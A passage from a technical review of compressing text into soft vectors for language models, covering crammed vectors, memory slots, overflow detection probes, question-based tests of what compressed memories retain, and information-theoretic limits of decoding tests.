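Progressive cramming is meant to remove the remaining errors by extending the text one token at a time. Each time Tarasov and colleagues add a token, they continue the search from the vector that reproduced the shorter text. They allow at most 1,000 steps for each new token and 10,000 for the whole text. If the search fails within these limits, they keep the last vector that reproduced its text in full.

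The number of steps per token ranged from a few to hundreds. Tokens that were less probable under the model without the vector tended to need more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the earlier finding that a crammed vector mainly supplies what the model can't predict.

Vectors that score 100% under teacher forcing can still produce errors under greedy decoding. In an appendix, Tarasov and colleagues report that such vectors reached a greedy accuracy of 68.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5% for Pythia-1.4B. Yet they say that their method guarantees a perfect text under greedy decoding, because a model that ranks the correct token first at every position, given the correct preceding tokens, never generates a wrong one.

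The failure is numerical. The search stops as soon as the correct token is ahead, even slightly. The software adds up the same numbers in a different order when it processes a whole text than when it writes token by token. The tiny difference in results is enough to reverse a near-tie, and one early reversal spoils the rest of the text. When Tarasov and colleagues made each writing step use the same computation as training, the model recovered most of the lost tokens. Requiring the correct token to lead by a clear margin during training also fixed most of the problem. The largest margin they tried raised greedy accuracy to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the average length of text that fitted fell from 1,438 tokens to 1,251.

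### Ordinary tasks with a crammed vector in front

Next, Tarasov and colleagues tested whether a model still works normally when it receives such a vector. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question, HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, and ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions. They crammed each item's text into a new vector and put that vector in front of the same text. The model chose the option to which it gave the highest average probability per token.

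The model therefore had everything it normally has, plus a vector that holds the same text. The table gives the scores for vectors made by progressive cramming and includes only items where the model reproduced the text perfectly under teacher forcing. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | HellaSwag, text only (%) | HellaSwag, vector and text (%) | ARC-Easy, text only (%) | ARC-Easy, vector and text (%) |
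|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 49.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6 | 37.0 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 | 40.8 | 63.5 | 43.3 |

Accuracy fell in every case, and Llama-3.1-8B, the most capable of the three, lost about 20 points on both benchmarks. Vectors from the original method reduced accuracy by about as much. The training objective covers only the tokens of the text itself, so a vector can disrupt the model's predictions for everything that comes afterwards without increasing the loss.

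SmolLM2 also scored 34.6% on HellaSwag and 30.9% on ARC-Easy when given the vector without the text. Some wrong options are implausible regardless of what comes before them, so part of these scores may not depend on the vector. Checking this would require the model's score with neither the vector nor the text.

The collapse was much more dramatic on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Here the models read five worked examples and a question and then had to write an answer. Tarasov and colleagues used 512 questions and tried three kinds of vector:

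| Model | No vector (%) | Random vector (%) | Vector holding the examples (%) | Vector holding examples and question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 56.1 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.2 | 27.0 | 21.3 | 4.8 |

In the last column, three of the models never wrote a recognisable answer. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the optimised vector itself causes the collapse, because a random vector does little harm. But a model scored 62.7% with a random vector, so it must also have had the question as text. In the last column, the model seems to have received the question only through the vector, since the paper contrasts this case with the one where ordinary text follows. If so, the random vector is not a proper control for it. A simpler explanation for the zeros is that the vector was optimised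 to make the model write out the prompt, so the model may have begun to recite the examples instead of answering.

It is fairer to compare the random vector with the one holding only the examples, because the question followed as text in both cases. Llama scored 15 points lower with the examples vector than with the random one, and Pythia scored 6 points lower. The differences for Gemma (3 points) and SmolLM2 (less than 1 point) could easily be chance with 512 questions. So a crammed vector can disturb a model more than a random one does, but on MMLU the only strong evidence comes from Llama.

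### Blocking attention layer by layer

Tarasov and colleagues used *attention knockout* to locate the disturbance. At a chosen layer, they set every other position's attention to the crammed vector to zero, so no information could flow directly from the vector to the text at that layer. They did this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and each time measured how well the model reproduced the crammed text under teacher forcing and its HellaSwag accuracy with the vector in front of the text.

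The first experiment blocked one layer at a time. Blocking one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reconstruction, so these layers take the information needed for the text from the vector. HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Blocking any one of the late layers, which pay the most attention to the vector, made almost no difference to either measure.

They then blocked layers cumulatively. When they worked upwards from the first layer, HellaSwag accuracy returned to its text-only level after the first several layers, while reconstruction broke down. When they worked downwards from the last layer, accuracy stayed low through most of the network and recovered only when the blocking reached the early layers. Accuracy must recover fully by the end of both sequences, since blocking every layer removes the vector's influence entirely, so the relevant comparison is how soon it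 recovers.

The asymmetry makes sense if the early layers copy information from the vector into the hidden states of the text. The information has spread by the late layers, so blocking attention to the vector there comes too late. When the early layers are blocked instead, the late layers can still attend to the vector, but that attention does little harm. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the heavy late attention is a symptom of cramming, not the cause of the lost accuracy. They found the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

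Reconstruction and the drop in HellaSwag accuracy both depend on the early layers, but they don't seem to depend on exactly the same computation. Blocking one early layer ruined reconstruction, while accuracy returned to normal only after several were blocked. It might therefore be possible to reduce the drop in accuracy and still reconstruct the text, although none of the knockouts did this.

### Equally good vectors, and directions that don't transfer

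Crammed vectors for the same text don't resemble each other, even when they start from the same point and only the step size differs. One would expect them to if they stored text in some regular code. Tarasov and colleagues took cases where two or more runs that differed only in step size reproduced the same text perfectly, and measured how each vector had moved from the common starting point.

The average cosine similarity between the movements ranged from 0.04 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.24 for Pythia-1.4B, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions in spaces of this size. So the movements had only a small component in common. The vectors' information gains differed by less than 2%, so they were about equally good.

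As further evidence, Tarasov and colleagues report that the vectors were on average 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as from the starting point. This is weaker evidence than the cosine similarities, because the largest steps were 15 to 43 times as long as the smallest, and steps of such different lengths can leave vectors far apart even if they moved in the same direction. For example, if one vector moved 1 unit and another moved 15 units the same way, they would be 14 units apart and an average of 8 units from the start, a ratio of 1.75.

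A second experiment asked whether vectors for different texts share a set of directions. It builds each vector as

$$e=Wz+b,$$

where the columns of $W$ are 256 directions, $z$ says how far to go along each of them, and $b$ is a fixed offset. When 50 texts shared one $W$ and $b$, trained on all of them together, SmolLM2-1.7B still reproduced 742 tokens on average, compared with 957 when every text had its own. But when Tarasov and colleagues kept the shared $W$ and $b$ fixed and optimised only $z$ for 50 new texts, the average fell to 9 tokens.

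So the shared directions had adapted to those particular texts. There were 256 directions for 50 texts, or about five per text, which may have been enough to fit each text individually. The result also casts doubt on the paper's claim that good vectors are so widespread that even 256 random directions would lead to some of them. If that were true, the fixed set should have worked for new texts too.

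This means that a list of directions and their meanings, learned from some crammed vectors, would probably not help anyone read others. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated code, though, because $Wz+b$ can express only linear relationships.

### Does reconstruction come from brittle steering?

Tarasov and colleagues interpret these results as *brittle steering*. On this view, a crammed vector alters the model's computation so that it outputs the right words, but doesn't represent the text's meaning in a form the model could use for anything else.

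The vectors can fairly be called "brittle." Tests on ten texts and four models measured how much of the area around each vector still gave more than 90% accuracy under teacher forcing. The tests covered only a flat slice through the space, but within it this area shrank about a hundredfold as the text grew from the first tokens to the longest that would fit. A small change to a vector that holds as much text as it can is therefore likely to destroy that text.

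They also found that converting a text to lower case sent the search in a quite different direction, and they take this as a sign that cramming depends more on the exact tokens than on meaning. This observation adds little, because the search can end in very different places even for the same text.

The paper's strongest claim is that such methods can achieve perfect reconstruction "while encoding nothing transferable". This confuses what a vector carries with what the model does with it. The vectors for Llama-3.1-8B supplied an average of about 4,400 bits of information about their texts, and the model could not have written those texts without it. A vector that steers the model to one exact text therefore carries information about that text.

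The lower HellaSwag and ARC-Easy scores show that the vector interfered with the model's reading of the text. The model was given the text and did not need the vector, so the scores leave open whether it could use the vector's content. A vector could interfere and still contain usable content.

A small experiment by Tarasov and colleagues provides some contrary evidence. They crammed a 32-token passage from each of 16 books into its own vector and had SmolLM2-1.7B generate 64 tokens from each vector. The model first recited the passage and then continued freely. A second language model rated the recitation adequate in 15 cases, the continuation relevant in 10 and coherent in 8. So the vector didn't always prevent sensible writing, at least with short passages. However, the model could have relied on the words it had just recited, and there are no ratings of continuations from the original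 text for comparison.

In the same experiment, Tarasov and colleagues also trained vectors with an added penalty for pushing the hidden states in the first few layers away from those of normal text. These vectors reproduced the passages equally well, and the number of coherent continuations rose from 8 to 10. Two texts are too few to establish an improvement. But if larger tests confirmed it, the brittleness would come at least partly from a training objective that rewards only the right words. They say the central open problem is to make one vector both perfectly reproducible and faithful in meaning.

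Their results show that perfect reconstruction doesn't prove that the model can use a text, or even that it will keep working normally. The vectors may still have meaning, though, and some vectors capable of reconstruction may not be brittle.

### From crammed vectors to memory slots

The same compressor has to work for many texts, so unlike crammed vectors, its memory slots can't be a separate arbitrary solution for each one. Many compressors are also trained on answers to questions, which directly rewards storing content the model can use.

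The question-answering scores suggest that a frozen reader can do more with the slots than recite them. With the compressor that Liu and colleagues trained, the reader reached an average F1 of 64.0 across four datasets at a compression ratio of 4, compared with 66.3 from the full text and 19.8 with no text. The training questions came from only one of the four datasets. On HotpotQA, one of the other three, the reader scored 54.7 from the slots, 64.6 from the full text and 24.8 with no text.

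Slots may also interfere with the reader's task. In another test, Liu and colleagues compressed worked examples of film-review classification and gave the reader the slots before each new review. With 750 tokens of examples compressed this way, it classified 87.6% of reviews correctly, compared with 95.0% when it read the examples as text and 90.6% when it had no examples. The compressor had been tuned on mathematics problems for this test, which may explain why the slots did slightly worse than no examples.

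So brittle steering doesn't describe memory slots in general, though it could well describe some, especially those from compressors trained only for reconstruction. Repeating the HellaSwag experiment with memory slots could test this. If a reader does worse with the slots and the original text than with the text alone, the slots must be interfering.

### Shrinking the compressed vectors

Zeng and Tan (2026), in *Frozen LLMs are Native Decoders for High-Norm Semantic Vectors*, studied memory slots by changing their length, also called the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In their first experiment, a small trained network turned a model's final hidden state for an image caption into a single vector, from which the same frozen model had to rebuild the caption. The resulting vectors were far longer than ordinary token embeddings:

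| Model | Average length, token embedding | Average length, compressed vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 199 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.54 | 299 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.38 | 279 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.17 | 236 |

The compressed vectors have norms about 200 times that of a token embedding in three of the models and almost 1,400 times in Mistral. They did convey the captions' content. When the model started with none of the caption's words, its reconstructions of 100 captions had a ROUGE-1 of 0.66 against the originals with the vector and 0.09 without it.

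For longer documents, Zeng and Tan trained a compressor that inserts a "landmark" token after every 4 or 16 tokens of text and turns each landmark into a memory slot for a frozen Mistral-7B. The slot vectors were about twice as long with a landmark every 16 tokens as with one every 4, which they attribute to each slot holding more information. They then multiplied the slots from the 4-token setting by factors from 1.0 down to 0.1, which changes a slot's length but not its direction. Scores on all four question-answering datasets dropped as the factor fell, and were close to zero at 0.1.

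Zeng and Tan suggest that a frozen model may use the vectors' great length to detect that they are dense with information. They leave open whether long vectors attract more attention or the model is insensitive to short ones.

Their figures suggest that the reader did not simply ignore the shortened slots. With no document at all, it had F1 scores of 15 to 35 on the four datasets. If it had ignored the slots, its scores should have fallen to about that level, but they fell to almost zero. The shortened slots apparently hurt the reader's performance, as a crammed vector does when it precedes a text that the model could read perfectly well without it.

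The attention explanation also has a problem, because these models rescale every vector to a standard length before they compute attention, so a slot's length should hardly affect the first layer. Length matters in later layers because each layer adds its output to the unscaled vector. Adding an output of length 10 at right angles turns a vector of length 200 by only 3°, but turns a vector of length 2 by 79°. A long slot may therefore work because its content survives the additions of many layers. Zeng and Tan did not test this.

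The experiment also doesn't show that compressed vectors have to be long. The compressor had learned to produce slots of a certain length for this reader, and almost any large change to the inputs a network was trained on is likely to hurt its performance. A stronger test would be to train a compressor whose slots must have the same length as ordinary token embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts stayed very close to real token embeddings and still worked, though a prompt for a classification task has to hold much less information than a compressed document.

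Crammed vectors, at least, do not seem to need a particular length. Tarasov and colleagues found equally good vectors at very different distances from their starting point, up to 15 times as far in Llama-3.1-8B and 43 times in Pythia-1.4B. They measured distance moved, not length, but vectors that differ this much in distance will usually differ in length too.

The two papers also disagree about what attention proves. Zeng and Tan plotted the reader's attention while it rebuilt a caption. The output tokens attended strongly to the compressed vector, especially in the deeper layers, and its contribution was still large after they multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors. They take this to confirm that the vector is the reader's main source of information. Tarasov and colleagues used knockouts to show that attention to crammed vectors can be strongest in late layers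 where blocking it changes almost nothing. The compressed vector surely is the main source in the caption test, because the reader has little other information, but the attention plots can't show which layers take information from it. Running the same knockouts on the landmark slots, at full length and shortened, would show whether shortening prevents the early layers from picking up the content or disrupts how the later layers use it.

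## Question tests and probes for missing details

Someone who relies on a memory made of vectors usually wants to know whether it still holds a particular fact, such as an allergy or a delivery date. A reconstruction can score 0.99 and still get the date wrong. *When Less is More* argues for testing compressed texts on realistic tasks instead. The simplest such test is to ask the reader model a question that depends on the fact.

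A single answer is weak evidence of what the memory slots contain, because the model may have learned the fact in training or may answer incorrectly even with the full text. The tester therefore asks the same question three times, once with the full text, once with the memory slots instead, and once with neither.

| Full text | Slots | Neither | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | The slots supplied what the question needed |
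| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The slots lost the detail, or the reader could not use it |
| Right | Right | Right | The reader already knew the answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The slots misled the reader |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The full text confused the reader and the slots did not, or it guessed |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reader ignored the slots, or they left out what misled it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The text itself misled the reader |
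| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, or the text does not answer it |

The test is most informative when the reader can't answer without the text. A tester can arrange this by using invented names and numbers, and can reduce lucky guesses by avoiding yes/no questions.

### Reading the scores

Published results are usually averages, which hide these patterns. The *xRAG* paper does report all three conditions, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reader and one retrieved passage per question. The last column below shows how much of the full passage's benefit remained when a single vector replaced it.

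| Dataset | Neither (%) | Full passage (%) | One vector (%) | Share of benefit kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 99 |
| Natural Questions | 30.3 | 42.7 | 39.1 | 71 |
| FactKG | 54.8 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | 27.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 60 |

On TriviaQA, the reader model did almost as well with the vector as with the passage, but it scored 57% with no passage. The vector kept the smallest share of the passage's benefit on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

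Two methods can have the same average accuracy but answer different questions correctly. *Enhancing RAG Efficiency with Adaptive Context Compression* (2025) measures two rates to show such differences. The *resilience rate* is the share of answers that were right without the text and stay right with it, and the *boost rate* is the share of wrong answers that the text corrects. In its tests, full text corrected more wrong answers than compressed text did, but also turned more right answers wrong. Compression may remove distractions, but high resilience alone doesn't show that the vectors hold useful content, because a reader that ignored them completely would have a perfect resilience rate and a boost rate of zero. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) reports a compressor that beat full text on both rates, which ignoring the vectors can't explain.

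A wrong answer doesn't always mean a missing fact. Xu and colleagues sorted LatentPress's failures into six types: refusals, blank outputs, endless repetition, two kinds of formatting fault, and well-formed answers with the wrong fact. They count only the last type as real loss of information, although a refusal may also be the reader's correct response to a missing detail.

Results depend just as much on the scoring rule. *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG on Natural Questions. Only 3.0% of its answers matched the reference exactly, but a language model judge gave the full set a score of 40.8%.

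Text compressors shorten a text but leave it readable, so a tester can see whether the evidence is still there and use that to check the question test itself. In a pilot study, *KEEP-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 200 queries with two answers each. The model got both answers right for 94.0% of queries when given the original text and 96.0% when given compressed text that kept all the evidence. Accuracy fell substantially when the compressed text had lost some of the evidence. Wrong answers are therefore a good sign of missing evidence when a strong model is given readable text. With slots, wrong answers could also come from the model's difficulty in using the vectors.

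### Overflow

Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict these failures without running the reader. They call a case *overflow* when the reader answers correctly from the full text and wrongly from the compressed one. For question $i$ with compressed context $C_i$, the definition is

$$O_i=\mathbf{1}\big(T_i^{\text{ref}}=1\ \wedge\ T_i(C_i)=0\big).$$

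Here $T_i(C_i)$ is 1 if the answer from the compressed context is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $T_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the full text. $O_i$ is 1 only when both conditions hold. For graded scores, they suggest counting any drop of at least a chosen size, but leave that for future work.

Belikova and colleagues say overflow occurs when a vector no longer contains enough information to answer the question. Their formula measures only answers, so it also counts as overflow cases where the vector contains the information but the model reading the vector fails to use it.

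The experiments used the public xRAG model and only those questions from SQuADv2, TriviaQA and HotpotQA that the reader model answered correctly from the full text. GPT-4o-mini judged the SQuADv2 answers. On the other two datasets, an answer counted as right if it contained a reference answer word for word. xRAG had been trained on all three datasets, so overflow may be more common on unfamiliar material.

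They did not ask the questions without any context, so an empty vector would pass whenever the model already knew the answer, which probably happened often on TriviaQA. A detector trained on these labels may partly learn which questions the model can answer from memory.

### Statistics of the vector

The first detectors used three statistics of the compressed vector, none of which depends on the question. *Sparsity* measures how far a few numbers dominate a vector $v$ of $d$ numbers:

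$$H(v)=\frac{\sqrt d-\lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

The numerator divides the sum of the absolute values by the vector's length. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and (2, 2, 2, 2) scores 0. *Excess kurtosis* is zero for numbers that follow a bell curve and positive when a few are unusually large. *Spectral entropy* treats the numbers as successive points on a wave, splits the wave into frequencies and measures how evenly its energy is spread over them:

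$$S(v)=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the energy at frequency $i$.

Belikova and colleagues expected informative vectors to have high sparsity, high kurtosis and low spectral entropy, and overflowed ones to resemble noise. These expectations can conflict. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) has the highest possible sparsity, but its spectral entropy is 90% of the maximum because a single spike contains every frequency. The order of the numbers in a model's vectors is also arbitrary, so it is unclear what a frequency would mean.

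Inside the reader, compressed vectors were 7% to 34% less sparse than ordinary tokens, and their kurtosis was lower in nearly every comparison. A linear classifier told the two apart with an AUC above 0.95. These differences could help an auditor detect compressed vectors in an input.

The spectral entropy results are hard to trust. The paper's text reports far higher entropy for compressed vectors than for ordinary tokens, but its tables report entropy 87% lower than for the original context's tokens. This difference is 87.0% or 87.1% for every dataset and layer, yet the tables show almost no difference between the compressed vectors and the other tokens in the compressed input. Such uniform figures suggest that entropy was computed differently for the compressed vectors and the original context's tokens.

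Together, the three statistics predicted overflow only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.58.

### Attention features and probes

Belikova and colleagues then tried features that depend on the question. They measured how much attention goes from the question's tokens to the compressed vector, how this compares with attention to other tokens, and how widely the attention spreads. Finally, they trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the vectors themselves. One version received only the context vector, while the other also received a question vector that the same search model and projector had produced.

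| Input to the detector | TriviaQA (AUC) | SQuADv2 (AUC) | HotpotQA (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text's length, perplexity and compressibility | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Vector statistics | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Attention in the reader | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Context vector | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Context and question vectors | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Longer and less predictable passages did not overflow much more often, though all the passages were fairly short. The best probes, which don't require running the reader, averaged 0.72. Adding hidden states from inside the reader hardly improved the score, so Belikova and colleagues conclude that compression determines overflow before generation begins. The result fits that conclusion but doesn't rule out failures in the reader, because if the reader often gets a certain type of question wrong, a probe can recognise that type in advance.

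Adding the question vector raised the AUC by 4 to 7 points. Belikova and colleagues take this as evidence that overflow comes from a mismatch between what the vector contains and what the question requires, and that a detector has to model the interaction between the two. Their own results give this little support. A linear probe computes

$$s=a\cdot x+b\cdot q+c,$$

where $x$ is the context vector, $q$ is the question vector and the rest are learned weights. It adds one score for the passage to another for the question. If it rates passage A as riskier than passage B for one question, it must do so for every question, so it can't detect a mismatch. Two-layer networks can, but they typically did less than one point better. The gain may therefore come mostly from recognising difficult questions. A probe that received only the question would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include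 one.

### What an AUC of 0.72 allows

An AUC of 0.72 means the probe gives a random overflow case a higher risk score than a random sound case 72% of the time. Anyone using the probe has to choose a score above which to distrust the vector and fetch the full text.

The table below is an illustration with 1,000 questions that the reader could answer from the full text. The overflow count of 300 is an assumption, as Belikova and colleagues do not report how common overflow was. The probe's scores are also assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, with a threshold halfway between them.

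| | Probe flags the vector | Probe accepts the vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 198 | 102 | 300 |
| No overflow | 238 | 462 | 700 |
| Total | 436 | 564 | 1,000 |

Without the probe, 30% of the answers would be wrong. With it, 102 of the 564 accepted vectors (18%) still give wrong answers, and more than half of the flagged vectors are sound. A stricter threshold would catch 270 of the 300 overflow cases but also flag about 473 sound vectors. The system would then have to fetch the full text for nearly three-quarters of the questions, and 12% of the answers from the remaining vectors would still be wrong.

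That may be good enough to save computing time on questions where errors do little harm, but it is not good enough for a question about a patient's allergy. Belikova and colleagues warn that the accuracy is relatively low and that the detector's mistakes could make people overconfident.

### One vector, two questions

If the vector for the earlier sentence, in which Dr Okafor opened a clinic in Leeds in March 2014, preserves everything except the year, it is sufficient for "Who opened the clinic?" but overflows for "When did it open?" Any score computed from the vector alone is the same for both questions, so a pass or fail verdict based on it will be wrong for one of them. However accurate such a score becomes, it cannot certify a vector and can at best estimate how often typical questions will fail.

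Estimates of that kind can still be useful. In *FlexComp*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained compressors that can write 1, 10 or 34 slots for each 510 tokens of text, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama reader. For 183,000 training questions that the reader could answer fairly well from 34 slots, they found the smallest number of slots that worked nearly as well. One slot was enough for 61% of the questions, 18% needed 10 and 21% needed 34. They then trained a small network to predict this number from the passage alone. Using its predictions raised the average compression ratio from 15 to between 158 and 236 and lowered the average F1 by at most 0.7 points.

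A score that ignores the question can allocate memory well on average, but it can't guarantee that the memory keeps a particular detail. To judge individual answers, Zhao and colleagues use the reader model's confidence, which is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. This confidence had a rank correlation of up to 0.58 with answer quality. When it is low, their system compresses the text again with more slots, so it has to keep the original text.

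More slots don't always help. On some inputs, the reader answered correctly from one slot but incorrectly from 34. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger set preserves surface details that can mislead the reader.

### Near-perfect copies and wrong answers

Ting, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Memorization-Utilization Gap* that models answered questions clearly worse from compressed slots than from the full text, even when the slots allowed near-perfect reconstruction. This suggests that lost information is not the only cause of wrong answers. The study used Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters as both compressor and reader. The compressor averages the final hidden states of every 16 tokens and passes the result through a linear layer to make one slot. Two marker tokens surround each slot, so the reader's input shrinks by a factor of only 5.3.

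After the first stage of training, the models copied web texts of up to 2,048 tokens with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.96. Ting and colleagues then trained them to answer questions from the slots, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded each answer a judge model accepted. The table gives average accuracy on three datasets used in training and five others.

| Reader's input | Training datasets (%) | Other datasets (%) |
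|---|---|---|
| 7B: full text | 83.1 | 71.9 |
| 7B: slots, before reinforcement learning | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| 7B: slots, after reinforcement learning | 82.1 | 67.0 |
| 32B: full text | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| 32B: slots, before reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 65.6 |
| 32B: slots, after reinforcement learning | 86.2 | 75.8 |

The compressor stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the slots did not change. With the same slots, the 32-billion-parameter reader gained 10 points on the other datasets. Many of its earlier wrong answers must therefore have occurred because it failed to use the slots, not because they lacked the information. Under the overflow formula, a question could count as overflow before this training but not after it, even though the vector was the same.

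Ting and colleagues attribute the gap to how much computation each task allows. A model that copies a text can unpack the slots one token at a time, while a model trained to answer directly has to find the fact and reason about it at once. After reinforcement learning, the reader often quoted relevant passages from the compressed text before answering. On questions that combine several facts, 61.8% of the larger model's responses contained at least 20 consecutive words from the source, up from 4.8% before. Quotations of that length are strong evidence that the wording was in the slots.

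One example asked whether Rangers or Celtic had won more of the football matches between them. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly named Rangers but gave them 152 wins, which is Celtic's total. Afterwards, it quoted the sentence with the correct figure of 159.

It is less certain that quoting caused the improvement. When Ting and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 50,300 examples that quote and then reason, its overall accuracy rose only from 64.9% to 66.7%, compared with 72.7% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that imitation teaches the form of quoting without making the quotations accurate. Preventing the trained model from quoting would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this.

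Ting and colleagues' description of their compression as "near-lossless" is too generous. The full-text models in their comparison had not received the same training on questions. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* compares its own compressor with full-text readers both with and without matching training. After reinforcement learning, its compressed reader scored 72.5%, compared with 70.5% for an untuned full-text reader and 76.8% for one with the same training. Ting and colleagues' smaller model also scored only 79.8% on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about single passages, compared with 92.3% from the full text. They attribute such gaps to ambiguous reference answers, but the same judge graded the full-text model against the same answers.

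A failed reconstruction can mislead in the opposite direction. At 4,096 tokens, the larger model's ROUGE-L fell to 0.82. But after training, it could find a planted sentence in texts of up to 120,000 tokens, averaging 9.8 out of 10. It could apparently recover a short relevant passage from texts far too long for it to copy in full.

Retraining the reader is one way to separate what slots contain from how well a particular reader uses them. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) instead trains a new decoder, using Badger's method. This decoder recovered much more of the text from the paper's own compressor than from ICAE or 500xCompressor, so the compressor's better question-answering scores probably reflect more retained information as well as a better fit to the reader.

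### The case against compressing everything

Liu, Jia and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same gap, arguing that training a compressor to preserve a whole document is harmful and unnecessary.

To show the harm, they trained a compressor on 10 million Wikipedia documents, with reconstruction as the only task and a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the reader. They then compressed a short biography of a naval officer. The reader could repeat the biography on request, but it also repeated the biography when told to output a specific string of random letters. It followed that same instruction when given the original text. When asked why the officer's son had left the naval academy, it wrote only the document's title and an empty content field.

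Attention plots showed that the reader attended mostly to the compressed vectors and little to the instruction. Liu, Jia and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the vectors for attracting attention but never rewards following another instruction. They argue that training turns the vectors towards a direction that most token embeddings share, then makes them longer, which further increases the attention they receive. The claim about length faces the same objection as Zeng and Tan's account, since models like this one rescale vectors before computing attention. The attention evidence also comes from a single document, and nobody tested whether the reader would follow the instruction if attention to the vectors were blocked.

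The case that full compression is unnecessary begins with the same biography. When the reader had the full text and a question about the grandson's occupation, it attended mainly to the few words that contained the answer. The compressor, which did not know the question, spread its attention over the whole document. If $E$ is the evidence for answer $A$ to question $Q$, and $Z$ and $Z_E$ are the compressed forms of the whole document and of the evidence alone, Liu, Jia and colleagues claim that

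$$I(A;Z\mid Q)<I(A;Z_E\mid Q).$$

Here $I$ is the information that the vectors give about the answer once the question is known. The inequality holds if space is so limited that storing irrelevant text displaces evidence. If there is enough space for both, full compression need not lose anything.

Their alternative, SeleCom, gives the compressor both the question and the document, and trains it on about 14 million generated questions instead of on reconstruction. The compressor replaces each document with two vectors, a compression ratio of about 82. The table shows the scores the judge model gave on HotpotQA with a Mistral reader and one document per question.

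| Reader's input | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No document | 30.0 |
| Full document | 58.6 |
| Full document, reader fine-tuned | 56.0 |
| ICAE, ratio of 4 | 53.8 |
| xRAG, ratio of 164 | 45.7 |
| SeleCom, ratio of 82 | 57.5 |

SeleCom matched the full text at a much higher compression ratio than ICAE. But ICAE, trained partly on reconstruction, kept 83% of the document's benefit, so its reader could still use the compressed document to answer questions. On Natural Questions, ICAE scored slightly below the reader with no document, 37.8% against 38.2%. Even the full document raised the untuned reader's score only to 41.0%, though, so ICAE had little benefit to preserve on that test.

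### Select first or unpack later

Both research groups agree that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good answers, but they disagree about the remedy. Liu, Jia and colleagues want the compressor to discard most of the text. Ting and colleagues keep the whole text in the slots and train the reader to unpack the parts it needs.

Ting and colleagues' results count against the claim that full compression is inherently incompatible with answering questions. They trained their compressor on reconstruction, continuation, summaries and questions, and trained their reader too. In the biography test, the reader was frozen and the compressor was trained only on reconstruction, so that test is better evidence against training for reconstruction alone than against full compression.

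Other recent work supports each side. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) found that its method needed a reconstruction loss, combined with a second training objective, to preserve fine detail. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026), which favours selective compression, reports better scores than ICAE, PISCO and SeleCom at several compression ratios.

SeleCom's compressor needs the question before it can write the vectors. This is a practical drawback for stored memory, because an agent that discards its conversation history has to compress it before anyone knows what the later questions will be. An auditor also can't test the stored vectors with new questions, since each question would require new vectors made from the original text.

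## What a decoding test can and cannot prove

In reconstructions, question tests, probes and verbalisations, a tester gives the vectors to a decoder and compares its output with something already known. The decoder may be the reader model, a small classifier or a second language model. Information theory limits what such a test can establish, and the limits depend on whether the test succeeds or fails.

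### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

Let $X$ be a text from some population of texts, and let $Z$ be the memory slots that a compressor makes from it. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits it takes to identify the text, and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the number it still takes for someone who has the slots. The mutual information is the difference,

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z).$$

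Suppose a note names one of eight hospital wards, all equally likely, so identifying the ward takes 3 bits. If the slots reveal only whether the ward number is odd or even, four wards remain, and identifying the right one takes 2 more bits. The slots therefore carry 1 bit about the ward.

The data processing inequality says that no computation on the slots can add information about the source. If a decoder computes its output $\hat X$ from the slots alone, then

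$$I(X;\hat X)\le I(X;Z).$$

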